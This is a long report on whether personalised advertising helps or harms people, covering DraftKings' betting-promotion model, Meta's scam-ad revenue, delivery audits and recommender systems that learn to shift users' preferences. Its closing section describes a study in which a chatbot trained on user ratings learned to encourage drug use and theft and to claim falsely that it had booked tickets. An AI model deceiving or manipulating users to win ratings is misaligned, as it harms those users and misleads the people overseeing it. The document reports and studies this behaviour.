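The same project collects data on prices, total spending and returned goods (Acquisti and Cheyre, 2025, *An Experimental Infrastructure to Investigate the Impact of Online Tracking*), so it could show whether people who see personalised ads buy more things that they later return. However, the trial could miss fairly large effects. If 7.1% of product searches end in a purchase, it can reliably detect only a change of at least 2.9 percentage points, or about 40% of that rate.

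*Experience and the Demand for Ad Personalization* (Farronato et al., 2026) addresses the possibility that people do not know which ad setting they prefer until they have tried both. The plan was to recruit about 1,500 Americans and offer some of them $25 to turn personalisation on or off at Google, Meta and Amazon, whichever they like less. Participants would rate how relevant and annoying the ads are, and say before and after the switch how much money they would want to change settings. If their preferences shift a lot, earlier surveys that asked people whether they like personalised ads should carry less weight. Neither registration includes results.

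### What the advertised products are like

An ad can be relevant and still lead to a poor deal. *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2023) reports two experiments in which each participant judged products from targeted ads and alternatives. The 489 participants in the first experiment knew less about the sellers in the targeted ads and considered the products lower in quality and higher in price, according to Digital Content Next's *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers* (2023). Digital Content Next is a trade body for online publishers, which compete with Meta and Google for advertising money.

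The ad auction may help explain the higher prices. Suppose two shops pay $30 wholesale for the same lamp. One sells it for $40, and 5% of the people who click its ad buy the lamp. The other charges $50, and 4% buy. A click is worth 50 cents to the cheaper shop and 80 cents to the more expensive one. If people are equally likely to click either ad, the more expensive shop can outbid the cheaper one and have its ad shown. A customer who buys from it pays $10 more than she would have at the cheaper shop.

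This would also happen in an auction without personal data, so it is an argument against relying on ads rather than against personalising them. To show that personalisation is to blame, researchers would have to compare products in targeted ads with products in untargeted ones. Defenders also argue that a cheaper lamp elsewhere is no use to someone who would never have looked for it. They can add that unfamiliar sellers are often the small or new firms that targeting is supposed to help. Participants who had never heard of a seller may also have rated its products lower for that reason alone.

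Privacy rules could also change the prices that everyone pays, so a ban on targeted ads could leave consumers better or worse off. Bird and Neeman (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy on Market Structure and Prices*, model a market in which shoppers search for products and firms can also send them targeted ads unless the law protects privacy. In the model, protecting privacy leaves shoppers worse off in total if firms charge different prices to people who search and people who come through ads, but better off if firms charge everyone the same price.

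### When companies lose tracking data

Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti observe in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* that supporters of regulation usually make ethical and legal arguments, while the advertising industry warns of economic harm. The industry's best numbers concern "offsite data", information about what people do on other companies' websites and apps. Meta uses it to decide who should see an ad.

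Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, estimated what advertisers on Meta pay to gain a customer they would not otherwise have had. They compared this with the cost on a small fraction of traffic for which Meta delivered the same campaigns as if it had no offsite data. Without the data, the median cost per extra customer would rise 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93, so $1,000 of advertising would bring in 20 new customers instead of 26. A shop that makes $45 on each new customer before advertising costs would make a profit at the lower price but lose money at the higher one.

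Small advertisers would lose more than large ones, a finding that the trade body NAI repeats in *Benefits of Tailored Advertising*. This fits the defenders' argument that firms like the climbing-shoe workshop can't afford to waste ads. But costs vary widely between advertisers. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* summarises an earlier version of the study, in which the cost per extra customer was about $5 for an advertiser at the 10th percentile and $173 for one at the 90th.

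One of the four authors works for Meta, and Wernerfelt used to. The estimate may also overstate the effect of a general ban. If every advertiser lost the data, impressions would be worth less to all of them, so they would probably bid less, and the lower prices would offset part of their loss. The study also doesn't show whether the extra customers were glad they bought. When a workshop loses a sale, the climber probably loses out too, but someone who would have bought a fake remedy is better off if its seller can't afford to find her.

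Apple made a similar cut in 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Apple's rule removes data only for people who refuse, while the experiment on Meta removed it for everyone in the test traffic. Such changes may indirectly raise the prices shoppers pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper by Meta employee Daniel Deisenroth and others, which found evidence that a fall in the effectiveness of digital ads raised prices in the United States and concentrated markets among fewer firms. If small sellers can no longer reach customers, their larger rivals have less reason to keep prices low.

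Websites that rely on advertising lose money too when they can't use third-party cookies, small files that let ad companies recognise the same person on different sites. Google planned to replace these cookies in its Chrome browser with a set of tools called Privacy Sandbox, but dropped the plan in April 2025. In tests, publishers earned about 30% less per impression with the new tools than with cookies, according to the UK competition regulator's figures in PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*. Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi's *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* examined more than 200 million impressions on over 5,000 publishers' sites. It found that the tools recovered only about 4% of the lost revenue, partly because few companies had adopted them and they made ads load more slowly, as Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet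 Cookies?* reports.

A news site that earns $10,000 a month from ads would lose $3,000 if its revenue per impression fell by 30%. It might cut staff, show more ads or put articles behind a paywall, and its readers would bear some of the loss. But the loss from a general ban may be smaller, because advertisers in the tests could move their money to the many people who still had cookies. If nobody had cookies, some of that money would probably come back.

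### Who gains and who pays

The gains are clearest for advertisers, especially small ones, and for the platforms and websites they pay. Users gain if the ads suit them and if ad revenue funds services they would otherwise buy or do without. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate in a simulation that users are better off in total with an ad-funded Facebook than with one funded by subscriptions, because a monetary price would drive away far more people than ads do. Given the choice, about 17% of the simulated users would pay to avoid ads. The simulation measures how ads affect people's use of Facebook, so it omits purchases that people later regret.

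Some users consistently see more ads than others. Ads made up 12.8% of the items in participants' Facebook feeds on average, and two-thirds of the variation in that share came from lasting differences between users. Age was the best predictor. Users whom the researchers expected to be more sensitive to ads had a share almost two percentage points lower than those expected to be less sensitive. This makes commercial sense, since a platform loses little by showing more ads to people who tolerate them, but the users who see the most ads are therefore not necessarily the ones who benefit most from them.

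Whether users gain or lose overall depends heavily on how researchers average the gains and losses. Suppose that personalisation is worth $1 a month to 99 users in 100, and costs the other user $200 a month through gambling or scams. The median user gains $1 a month, so a survey of median valuations would show a small benefit. A regulator who added up everyone's money would find an average loss of $1.01 per user.

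For the typical Facebook user, the evidence points to a small effect, probably a gain or loss of no more than a few dollars a month. This fits the sceptics' view that ads make little difference to most people's welfare, and the ad-swapping experiment gives defenders some reason to think that targeting improves Facebook's ads. Neither finding rules out the critics' view that a minority of users lose heavily, because none of the completed experiments was designed to identify such users.

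## Whether harmful ads reach the people most likely to be hurt

The harm gambling ads do depends on who receives them. A betting site's bonus offer is of no interest to someone who never gambles, but it can lead a recovering gambler to lose her savings.

### How a system finds vulnerable people without looking for them

If a vulnerability makes people more likely to respond to an ad and is reflected in their data, a system that predicts responses will show them that ad more often, even if nobody has defined vulnerability or told the system to look for it.

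Suppose a scammer advertises an investment that promises 10% a week and bids $3 a click. The ad could be shown to a woman who has just lost her job and spends her nights searching for ways to make money, or to someone with a steady income who rarely clicks on ads. For both, the best competing ad is worth $15 per 1,000 impressions to the platform. At first the system has no data on the scam ad, so it predicts a click-through rate of 0.6% for everyone. It then updates its predictions based on how these two and people with similar histories respond.

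| Stage | Person | Predicted CTR | Value of scam ad per 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | Out of work | 0.6% | $18 | Sees the scam |
| Before learning | Steady income | 0.6% | $18 | Sees the scam |
| After learning | Out of work | 2% | $60 | Sees the scam |
| After learning | Steady income | 0.2% | $6 | Sees the competing ad |

The scammer also pays less per click. Under the second-price rule, he has to match the competing ad's $15 per thousand impressions. That cost him $2.50 a click when the system predicted six clicks per thousand, but it costs him 75 cents now that the system predicts 20 for the woman who is out of work. If he asks the platform to optimise for deposits instead of clicks, the system learns from the people who sent him money.

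The system doesn't have to be very accurate to concentrate an ad on vulnerable people. Suppose that 5,000 people in a town of 100,000 are vulnerable to a scam, and a crude model picks out half of them, along with 10% of everyone else. The scam ad then goes to 2,500 vulnerable people and 9,500 others, so vulnerable people make up 21% of its audience but only 5% of the town. A vulnerable person is five times as likely as anyone else to see the ad, even though most of the people the model picks are not vulnerable, as sceptics who consider targeting too inaccurate would expect.

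Platforms' quality scores may not stop harmful ads from reaching the people most likely to be hurt. The scores rely partly on people hiding or reporting ads, and someone who believes a scam has no reason to report it until they have lost money.

The same mechanism can help people. A system trained to predict calls to a gambling helpline would show the helpline's ads to people with gambling problems. Whether the mechanism does harm depends on what the ad offers and which outcome the system is trained to predict.

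### How DraftKings scored its customers

DraftKings, a US betting company with 11 million users, offers sports betting and an online casino, and gives customers free bets and deposit bonuses to encourage them to play. Choosing who gets these promotions is much the same problem as choosing an ad, though the promotions don't go through an ad auction. The company took in about $8.7 billion in gross betting revenue in 2025 and gave away about $3 billion in promotions, according to El Diario NY's *DraftKings usó IA para identificar a los apostadores que más perdían* (2026). The $3 billion covers promotions to all customers, not only those chosen by a model.

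On 19 September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that DraftKings had used machine learning to direct promotions to customers likely to lose money after receiving them. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 former employees and reviewed research memos, presentations, Slack messages and records of experiments on customers, according to The Western Journal's *Insiders Say Sports Gambling Giant Specifically Targets Bettors*.

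Data scientists trained the 2023 model on past records, and Jayden Butts, then a data analyst at the company, had the job of testing it on real customers. Each week it took in a customer's recent activity, including how often she bet, her account balance and her losses, and produced a score that staff called "elasticity", the economics term for how strongly one thing responds to a change in another. Here it meant how much more a customer would bet if she received a promotion. Customers with below-average scores got fewer incentives. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* quotes Butts as saying that the central question was whether a customer would give the company more than it gave her, and if she would, the response was to "open the floodgates".

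An example with two casino players shows what such a score rewards. The company can offer either player a $20 bonus.

| Player | Expected loss without the bonus | Expected loss with it | Company's gain after paying for the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $105 | −$15 |
| Second | $60 | $110 | $30 |

The company does better by giving the bonus to the second player, although the first loses more without one. The model is estimating what is called lift for other ads. But an online casino's revenue is what its customers lose, so a model that picks players for the extra revenue a bonus will bring in is picking those it predicts will lose more because of the bonus. Butts told the *Times* that, on purely financial logic, the best investment would be a problem gambler.

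CzechCrunch's *AI pomáhá sázkovému kolosu vytipovat problémové gamblery* reports that DraftKings tested the model on about 5,000 online casino players before extending it, and that a 2023 research memo found revenue from online slot machines was the most elastic. Six former employees said the company kept refining similar methods, including for sports betting.

### Rejected safeguards and a shelved model

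Two former analysts who worked on promotional models said they had separately asked for safeguards to keep the models from targeting vulnerable gamblers. They said managers refused and told them that protecting customers was another department's job. CzechCrunch reports that this department, responsible gaming, has about 50 of the company's 5,000 employees.

Other employees were working on a model to predict which customers were about to develop a gambling problem. Nestor Hernandez, a former data scientist, said deposits, withdrawals and attempts to win back losses could give a few days' or weeks' warning. Jake Shannin, also on the team, said even simple rules did better than guessing. The team was due to present its work to company officials in early 2025, but the meeting was cancelled on the day. Two former employees said DraftKings had also shelved two other attempts to build such a model.

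Lori Kalani, the company's chief responsible gaming officer, confirmed that its leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling. She said the approach "wasn't evidence-based" and that the existing system was better.

Her objection is stronger against using the model to close accounts than against using it to withhold bonuses such as free bets. Suppose a model flags 1,000 customers and only 200 of them are heading for trouble. Closing all 1,000 accounts would be unfair to 800 people. If the company instead withheld a bonus from all 1,000 for a month, those 800 would lose very little and the other 200 might benefit a good deal, so the model could be accurate enough for this use even if it were too inaccurate for deciding who may gamble.

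### What supports each claim about DraftKings

The claims about DraftKings rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Revenue from slot machines responded most to promotions | A 2023 research memo seen by the *Times* |
| Data science improved margins on promoted sports bets by 13% in 2025 | An executive's statement to investors |
| The company scored casino players every week and gave high scorers more incentives | Former employees, including the analyst who tested the model |
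| Managers refused safeguards | Two former analysts |
| The company decided not to predict problem gambling | Former employees; Kalani confirms the decision but disputes their view of it |
| The company broke the law by not telling customers how it used AI | An allegation in a lawsuit |

DraftKings says the *Times* built its report on a false premise. It says it bases promotions on customers' "sustained, engaged use of our platform", not on their losses. Co-founder Paul Liberman told Louisiana's gambling regulator that the company does not use AI to target losing gamblers "by any means", according to ProPublica's *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*.

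The two accounts are closer than they seem, because a company can ignore how much a customer has already lost and still favour people whose losses it expects to rise. Many people with a gambling problem also show sustained, engaged use. Figures on how much promoted customers lose would help settle the question, but *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the company withheld its loss and revenue figures when it answered three members of Congress in November.

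Individual cases show that promotions reach people in trouble. Bryan Biehl lost about $70,000 gambling online, more than half of it through DraftKings, and started therapy in late 2024. The *Times* reviewed emails showing that he received 40 promotions in the first two weeks of that December. ProPublica's *I Investigated the Online Sports Betting Industry. DraftKings Shut Down My Account* describes how a reporter deliberately bet like a problem gambler, with advice from addiction specialists and recovering addicts. After he had lost about $6,000 in three weeks, DraftKings made him a VIP and gave him a personal host. Over ten weeks he also received some 30 messages about responsible gambling. Kalani said that the system had worked as intended and warned against drawing broad conclusions from one customer.

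ProPublica's *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* follows Joe Early, a customer who reached the second-highest VIP tier as his losses approached $100,000. He had emptied his retirement account and stolen from his grandfather. DraftKings sent him nearly 300 messages about responsible gambling, along with a stream of promotions. None of these cases shows that the elasticity model selected anyone. A simple rule that rewards heavy betting would have produced the same result and just as much harm.

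In the lawsuit, Daniel Vest, a West Virginia customer, says he received at least 70 promotional messages in one month. He wants to represent everyone the company's model flagged as likely to respond to incentives, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI Gambling Promotions Lawsuit*. The federal court in Boston has not certified the class or ruled on the claims, which DraftKings denies. Louisiana's regulator has extended the company's licence by only four months while it investigates, and has scheduled a renewal hearing for 18 February 2027. The regulator has found no violation so far, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings Louisiana License Extension*. Ohio's regulator has proposed banning direct marketing to customers for 48 hours after they set a betting limit. The ProPublica reporter received a push notification promoting new bets 30 minutes after he set his limit.

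### Scam ads on Facebook and Instagram

Unlike DraftKings, which chooses promotions for its own customers, Meta delivers ads for millions of other businesses, some of them criminal. On 6 November 2025, the news agency Reuters began publishing a series based on internal Meta documents. The series won a Pulitzer Prize and appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

According to those documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. A narrower category, scam ads with clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion of these ads a day, or roughly four for each person who uses its apps daily.

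Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. That threshold protects honest businesses from mistaken bans, but it also lets many frauds continue. If the system correctly rates 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be frauds, 90 of them are frauds, and Meta would let all 100 continue to avoid banning the ten honest ones. Meta also let repeat offenders keep advertising. A small advertiser could promote financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some large spenders collected more than 500 strikes.

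Suspected scammers below the threshold had to pay more to win an auction. Meta called these surcharges "penalty bids" and hoped they would make scams less profitable. Reuters does not give the formula, but the earlier example shows a possible weakness. If the platform counts only half of the scammer's $3 bid, the scam ad's value for someone with a predicted click-through rate of 0.8% falls from $24 to $12 per thousand impressions, and it loses to the competing ad at $15. For the woman who is out of work, it falls from $60 to $30, and the scam still wins. The penalty therefore removes the ad only for people who probably wouldn't have clicked, and those most likely to click still see it. The scammer pays $1.50 for each of the woman's clicks instead of 75 cents, so the platform earns twice as much from showing her the scam.

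The same documents also contain the most direct evidence for the response-predictor mechanism. People who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, according to the documents, because Meta's personalisation system is designed to match ads to people's interests. Reuters gives no figure for how many more, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Automated ad-writing tools can add to the problem. In November 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz placed test ads asking people whether they wanted a 10% weekly return. Meta's Advantage+ tool generated ten AI-written variants, one beginning, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It offered to run all of them and spend his budget on whichever did best. Horwitz declined, but his own version still reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for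 work. Horwitz told everyone who replied that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

### Meta's reply and what followed

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. He also said tests of the penalty bids had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, which counts against the idea that Meta introduced them to make money.

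A fall in reports is encouraging but hard to interpret, because people may stop reporting if they think nobody will act. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers who had messaged users.

According to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this was a projection, not a hard limit. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from ads for scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Even if it met these targets, the ads would still bring in billions of dollars a year.

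Reuters also reported in December 2025 that Meta had estimated it would cost about $2 billion to check every advertiser's identity, and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking those who failed verification. In Meta's own tests, the checks quickly cut scam ads by as much as 29% in places that required them, such as Taiwan. But Meta's system then showed the ads blocked in Taiwan more often in other countries, and Meta acknowledged in an internal document that the harm would move too. A person's exposure to scams therefore depends partly on how strict other countries' rules are. Stone said that verification works best alongside other measures, and that 70% of Meta's revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified.

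Two US senators have asked federal regulators to investigate. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, alleging that it knowingly exposed users to fraud, which Meta denies. The European Commission sent Meta a formal request for information about scam ads.

### Audits of who sees which ads

The DraftKings and Meta documents show what the companies knew, but contain little information about which users saw the most harmful ads. Outside researchers have studied this by buying ads and recording who receives them, and by recruiting users and collecting the ads they see.

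For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran Facebook ads for different jobs with the same audience settings and compared who received them. The audience for lumber industry jobs was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver jobs was about 75% Black. Facebook didn't report viewers' race, so the team used voter records to build audiences with white and Black voters in different regions, then inferred race from the regions where the ads appeared.

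The team also tested whether people's reactions alone could explain such differences. They made ads with pictures so transparent that people would see only a blank image, though software could still read them. Facebook delivered these ads with nearly the same skew as the visible versions. Viewers couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's system must have used the content of the image to predict who would be interested.

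In these cases, people lost out because they didn't see an ad. A woman who would have taken a job in forestry never learned about it, even though the employer had not asked to exclude her. The ads for ordinary jobs show that delivery can sort people by sex and race even when the targeting is neutral, but they don't show that it sends harmful ads to vulnerable people.

In a 2019 settlement with US civil rights groups, Meta agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. The settlement didn't change how Meta delivered ads within the targeted audience. A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department led to the Variance Reduction System, which Meta introduced for housing ads in January 2023 and later extended to job and credit ads. The system compares the people who have seen an ad with the audience that was eligible to see it, and adjusts the ad's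 bids to make the two groups more alike. Meta agreed to reduce the gap to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. A platform can therefore constrain delivery when it has to, but Meta's system doesn't cover ads for betting or investments.

For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues collected the ads that 132 American users saw over three months and sorted more than 32,000 of them into categories. The participants also rated their own ads, which helped the team identify the kinds people found problematic, such as deceptive ads and clickbait. Older people and members of minority groups were more likely to see problematic ads. Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22% of these ads, so the team inferred that Facebook's delivery system was partly responsible for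 the pattern.

The study had only 132 participants, so its comparisons between groups rest on a few dozen people each. For the other 78% of problematic ads, the advertiser's targeting may also have contributed. Age is only a rough guide to vulnerability, since many older people recognise a scam at once. The study is reasonable evidence of unequal exposure, but it does not measure how much anyone lost.

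A larger Australian study, *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026), covers 435,000 ad impressions from 891 Facebook users. Disadvantaged users saw a disproportionate number of gambling ads. When the researchers gave a language model only the ads users had seen, it predicted the users' education, employment status and party preference more accurately than estimates based on census data, and about as accurately as human judges or more so.

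Such guesses can succeed only if different kinds of people receive different ads, so the study shows that delivery still depends on traits like these or on behaviour that goes with them. A second danger is that anyone who can see a person's ads, such as the maker of a browser extension, could use them to infer things the person never disclosed. The study does not show that the platform itself had inferred those traits, or that people who saw more gambling ads gambled more.

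The audits and Meta's own documents make it hard to argue that harmful ads seldom reach vulnerable people. The evidence that personalisation makes this worse is suggestive but weaker, because no audit compares the ads vulnerable people see with the ads they would see without personalisation.

### Deliberate targeting or a by-product

A company looking for profitable customers could end up offering a bonus to the same people as a company deliberately looking for problem gamblers. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know what the company trained its system to do, what affects the system's choices, and what staff did once they learned about the results.

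On 9 October 2026, Massachusetts's gambling regulator sent a questionnaire to all seven of the state's licensed mobile sportsbooks. The regulator asked whether higher losses, more frequent betting or signs of harm can make a customer more likely to receive an offer, according to ReadWrite's *Sportsbook AI Marketing*. A company that answers no has to describe the controls that prevent this.

To test whether gambling losses affect the bonus a customer is offered, an investigator could raise the losses in the customer's record from $200 to $2,000, leave everything else the same and run the model again. A larger bonus would show that they do. If the bonus doesn't change, the model may still be relying on something that goes with heavy losses, such as deposits at three in the morning, so the investigator should also check who receives the bonuses. If the 2% of customers who later ask the company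 to bar them had received 12% of its bonuses, the system would be favouring people in trouble, whatever inputs it used.

That test can't establish intent, which depends on what people at the company knew and decided. If the former analysts' accounts are right, DraftKings was warned that its models might target vulnerable gamblers and chose not to add safeguards, so the harm may have started as a by-product but was at least foreseen after that. Meta's personalisation system probably sends more scams to people who click on them without anyone having wanted that. But managers set the 95% threshold and the limit on lost revenue when they already had estimates of the fraud.

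The difference hardly matters to someone who has lost her savings, but it matters more to a judge, or to anyone who, like Susser and colleagues, counts only intentional influence as manipulation.

The difference also affects which remedies would work. A rule against deliberately targeting problem gamblers would stop a marketer who asks for a list of them. It would do little about a system that finds them by predicting revenue, because nobody has to ask for such a list. Protecting them would require a regulator to make companies measure who receives promotions and withhold promotions from people who show signs of harm. The shelved DraftKings model was an attempt to identify such people.

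## Whether a learning system has a reason to change its users

The scam ads on Facebook reached people who were already likely to click. Stuart Russell worries that a system trained on clicks may also change people so that they click more. The argument is easy to check with arithmetic, and researchers have reproduced the effect in simulations. There is much less evidence from real users. In the best of it, using a long-run measure led a company to show fewer and better ads.

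### The argument and an example

Reinforcement learning takes account of both an ad's immediate reward and its effect on the person's state. That state includes her preferences, even if the system has no direct record of them, because they affect what she will click later. An ad that changes her preferences therefore changes the value of her next state, and a policy that maximises long-run reward will change them whenever the later gain exceeds the value of the clicks lost now.

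Suppose a woman who doesn't gamble clicks an ad for running shoes 10% of the time. She clicks a betting ad only 5% of the time, but each showing has a 20% chance of turning her into a regular gambler, who clicks betting ads 30% of the time from then on. The discount factor γ, which sets how much later clicks count, is 0.9. Showing her the shoe ad at every visit is worth 0.10 / (1 − 0.9), or 1.0. Once she gambles, showing her betting ads is worth 0.30 / (1 − 0.9), or 3.0. The value V of showing betting ads from the start is:

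V = 0.05 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × V)

This gives a V of about 2.1, so the betting ad is worth twice as much as the shoe ad even though it gets half as many clicks today. The betting ad has the higher value whenever γ is above about 0.56. A system that considers only the current visit compares 5% with 10% and never chooses the betting ad. But if the system adds up expected clicks over just three visits, starting with the betting ad already gives a higher total, 0.33 compared with 0.30.

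A real ad is very unlikely to have a 20% chance of creating a lasting habit. The next table shows how far ahead the system would have to plan if the chance were smaller. The last column is 1 / (1 − γ), a rough measure of how many visits the system takes into account.

| Chance that one showing creates the habit | Betting ad wins if γ is above | Approximate planning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.56 | 2 visits |
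| 5% | 0.83 | 6 visits |
| 1% | 0.96 | 26 visits |
| 0.1% | 0.996 | 250 visits |

The horizon also has to be longer if the habit fades. If a new gambler had a 50% chance of losing interest after each visit, γ would have to be above 0.77 in the first row. Weak effects are also harder to learn, because a system needs far more data to distinguish them from chance. The incentive can therefore exist even when no system can act on it.

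In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) argue in causal terms that a system has what they call an instrumental goal to change someone's interests if it can change them and doing so would raise its expected reward. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The platform has identical records of them, yet Alice is more likely to click an article about national politics. Alice's hidden interest affects future rewards, and the articles she sees may affect that interest, so a system could gain clicks by changing it.

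Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish a system that could learn to change people's interests from one that has learned to do so. Their test is whether the system would have learned a different policy if its choices had no effect on people's interests. In the betting example, it would have when γ is 0.9, because it would have learned to show the shoe ad instead.

Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use reinforcement learning for recommendations. But most publicly documented ad systems, such as LinkedIn's email system, plan very little.

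### How a short-sighted system can acquire the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that even if a company trains its ranking model only on immediate clicks to avoid giving it an incentive to change users, the way the company selects and retrains its models can bring that incentive back.

Suppose the company trains two versions of its model on immediate clicks and runs them on separate groups of users. Because of a quirk in training, one version shows betting ads to people who don't gamble. With the numbers from the example, its users click 5% of the ads at their first visit but about 27% at their tenth, while the other group clicks 10% throughout. If the company compares the two versions at the tenth visit, it will keep the one that turned users into gamblers. Further training on immediate clicks would tend to correct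 the quirk, but selecting models by their later results preserves it.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with population-based training, a method that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies the learners' settings. In one test, each learner played a game against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next, so a learner trained only on the current round should not cooperate. Learners almost never cooperated when the team trained them without selection, but they often did with selection from a large population.

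This could also happen without selection. The team ran a simple reinforcement learner that ignored future rewards, and in three of five runs it still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It rarely changed its choice from one round to the next, so it credited cooperating now with points it had earned by cooperating before. An ad system that kept showing someone betting ads could make a similar mistake by crediting today's ad with a click that earlier ads had made more likely.

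Those tests had no users, real or simulated. Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news service in which readers became more interested in a topic whenever the system put it at the top, and used the service more if they liked the top article. With selection, the system predicted clicks more accurately, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests weak systems could not exploit the effect. The team built the changes in interest into the simulation, so it shows that selection can speed up such changes, but not that real readers behave this way.

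Short-sighted systems can also change people without any incentive to do so. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyse a mathematical model in which people move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. A person's preferences p and an item's features q are lists of numbers, and their product p·q measures how much she likes the item, from −1 to 1. After each showing, her preferences become:

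new p = p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to the same length as before

Here η sets how strongly each showing affects her. If η is 0.1 and she starts with a mild liking of 0.5, seeing the same item ten times raises her liking to 0.83, and twenty times to 0.97. A system in this model can get high ratings by repeatedly showing her almost anything she mildly likes. The model leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge has the opposite effect. This is a serious omission for ads, since many people get tired of seeing the same one.

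### Simulated users with changing preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans also used a simulation to test whether a planning system would learn to change people. A reinforcement learning system recommended 30 political posts in a row to each of five simulated users, choosing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. The simulation assumed that posts from the opposing side made users more partisan, and so more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

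The system learned a three-stage strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. It then mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. In the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it recommended what the user already liked.

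A much simpler rule got a similar number of clicks. It chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the system kept learning to polarise people when a harmless policy was about as good. The same result suggests that a company in this simulated world would lose little by forbidding the polarising strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their model of polarisation as greatly simplified, and they chose the size of the effect.

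Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure and prevent such changes, again with simulated users. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users started near 130 degrees but behaved more predictably near 80 and 270 degrees, so a system could get more engagement from them there. The team chose this setting because it gives a planning system a reason to shift users' preferences, and warned that real settings may not.

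The researchers judged the content each user chose against three sets of preferences: those she had at the time, those she started with, and her "natural" preferences, which she would have developed if she had seen random recommendations. They then trained systems with a penalty for content that did badly against the last two. The table gives the average total over a session.

| System | Judged by current preferences (engagement) | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
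|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by 31% by giving people content that was worthless or worse by their original standards. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty worked well on the planning system, but it cut engagement by 30%, to below what the short-sighted system achieved without a penalty. The paper describes this reduction as slight, but few businesses that depend on engagement would agree.

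To apply the penalty to real people, a company would need to estimate preferences it cannot observe. Carroll and colleagues propose training a model on records of what people saw and chose. The model infers the preferences behind those choices and simulates how a new policy would change them before anyone uses it. In their tests, a system trained against this model did almost as well as one trained directly on the simulated users. The model also ranked the policies correctly, but it underestimated the harm from the policy that plans without a penalty, the one a company would most need to check.

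### Language models trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a similar incentive in chatbots. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

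In the first experiments, every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and theft in conversations that resembled therapy, and to agree with extreme political views. When its booking tool failed, it told customers it had booked their tickets, because they gave bad ratings if it admitted the error.

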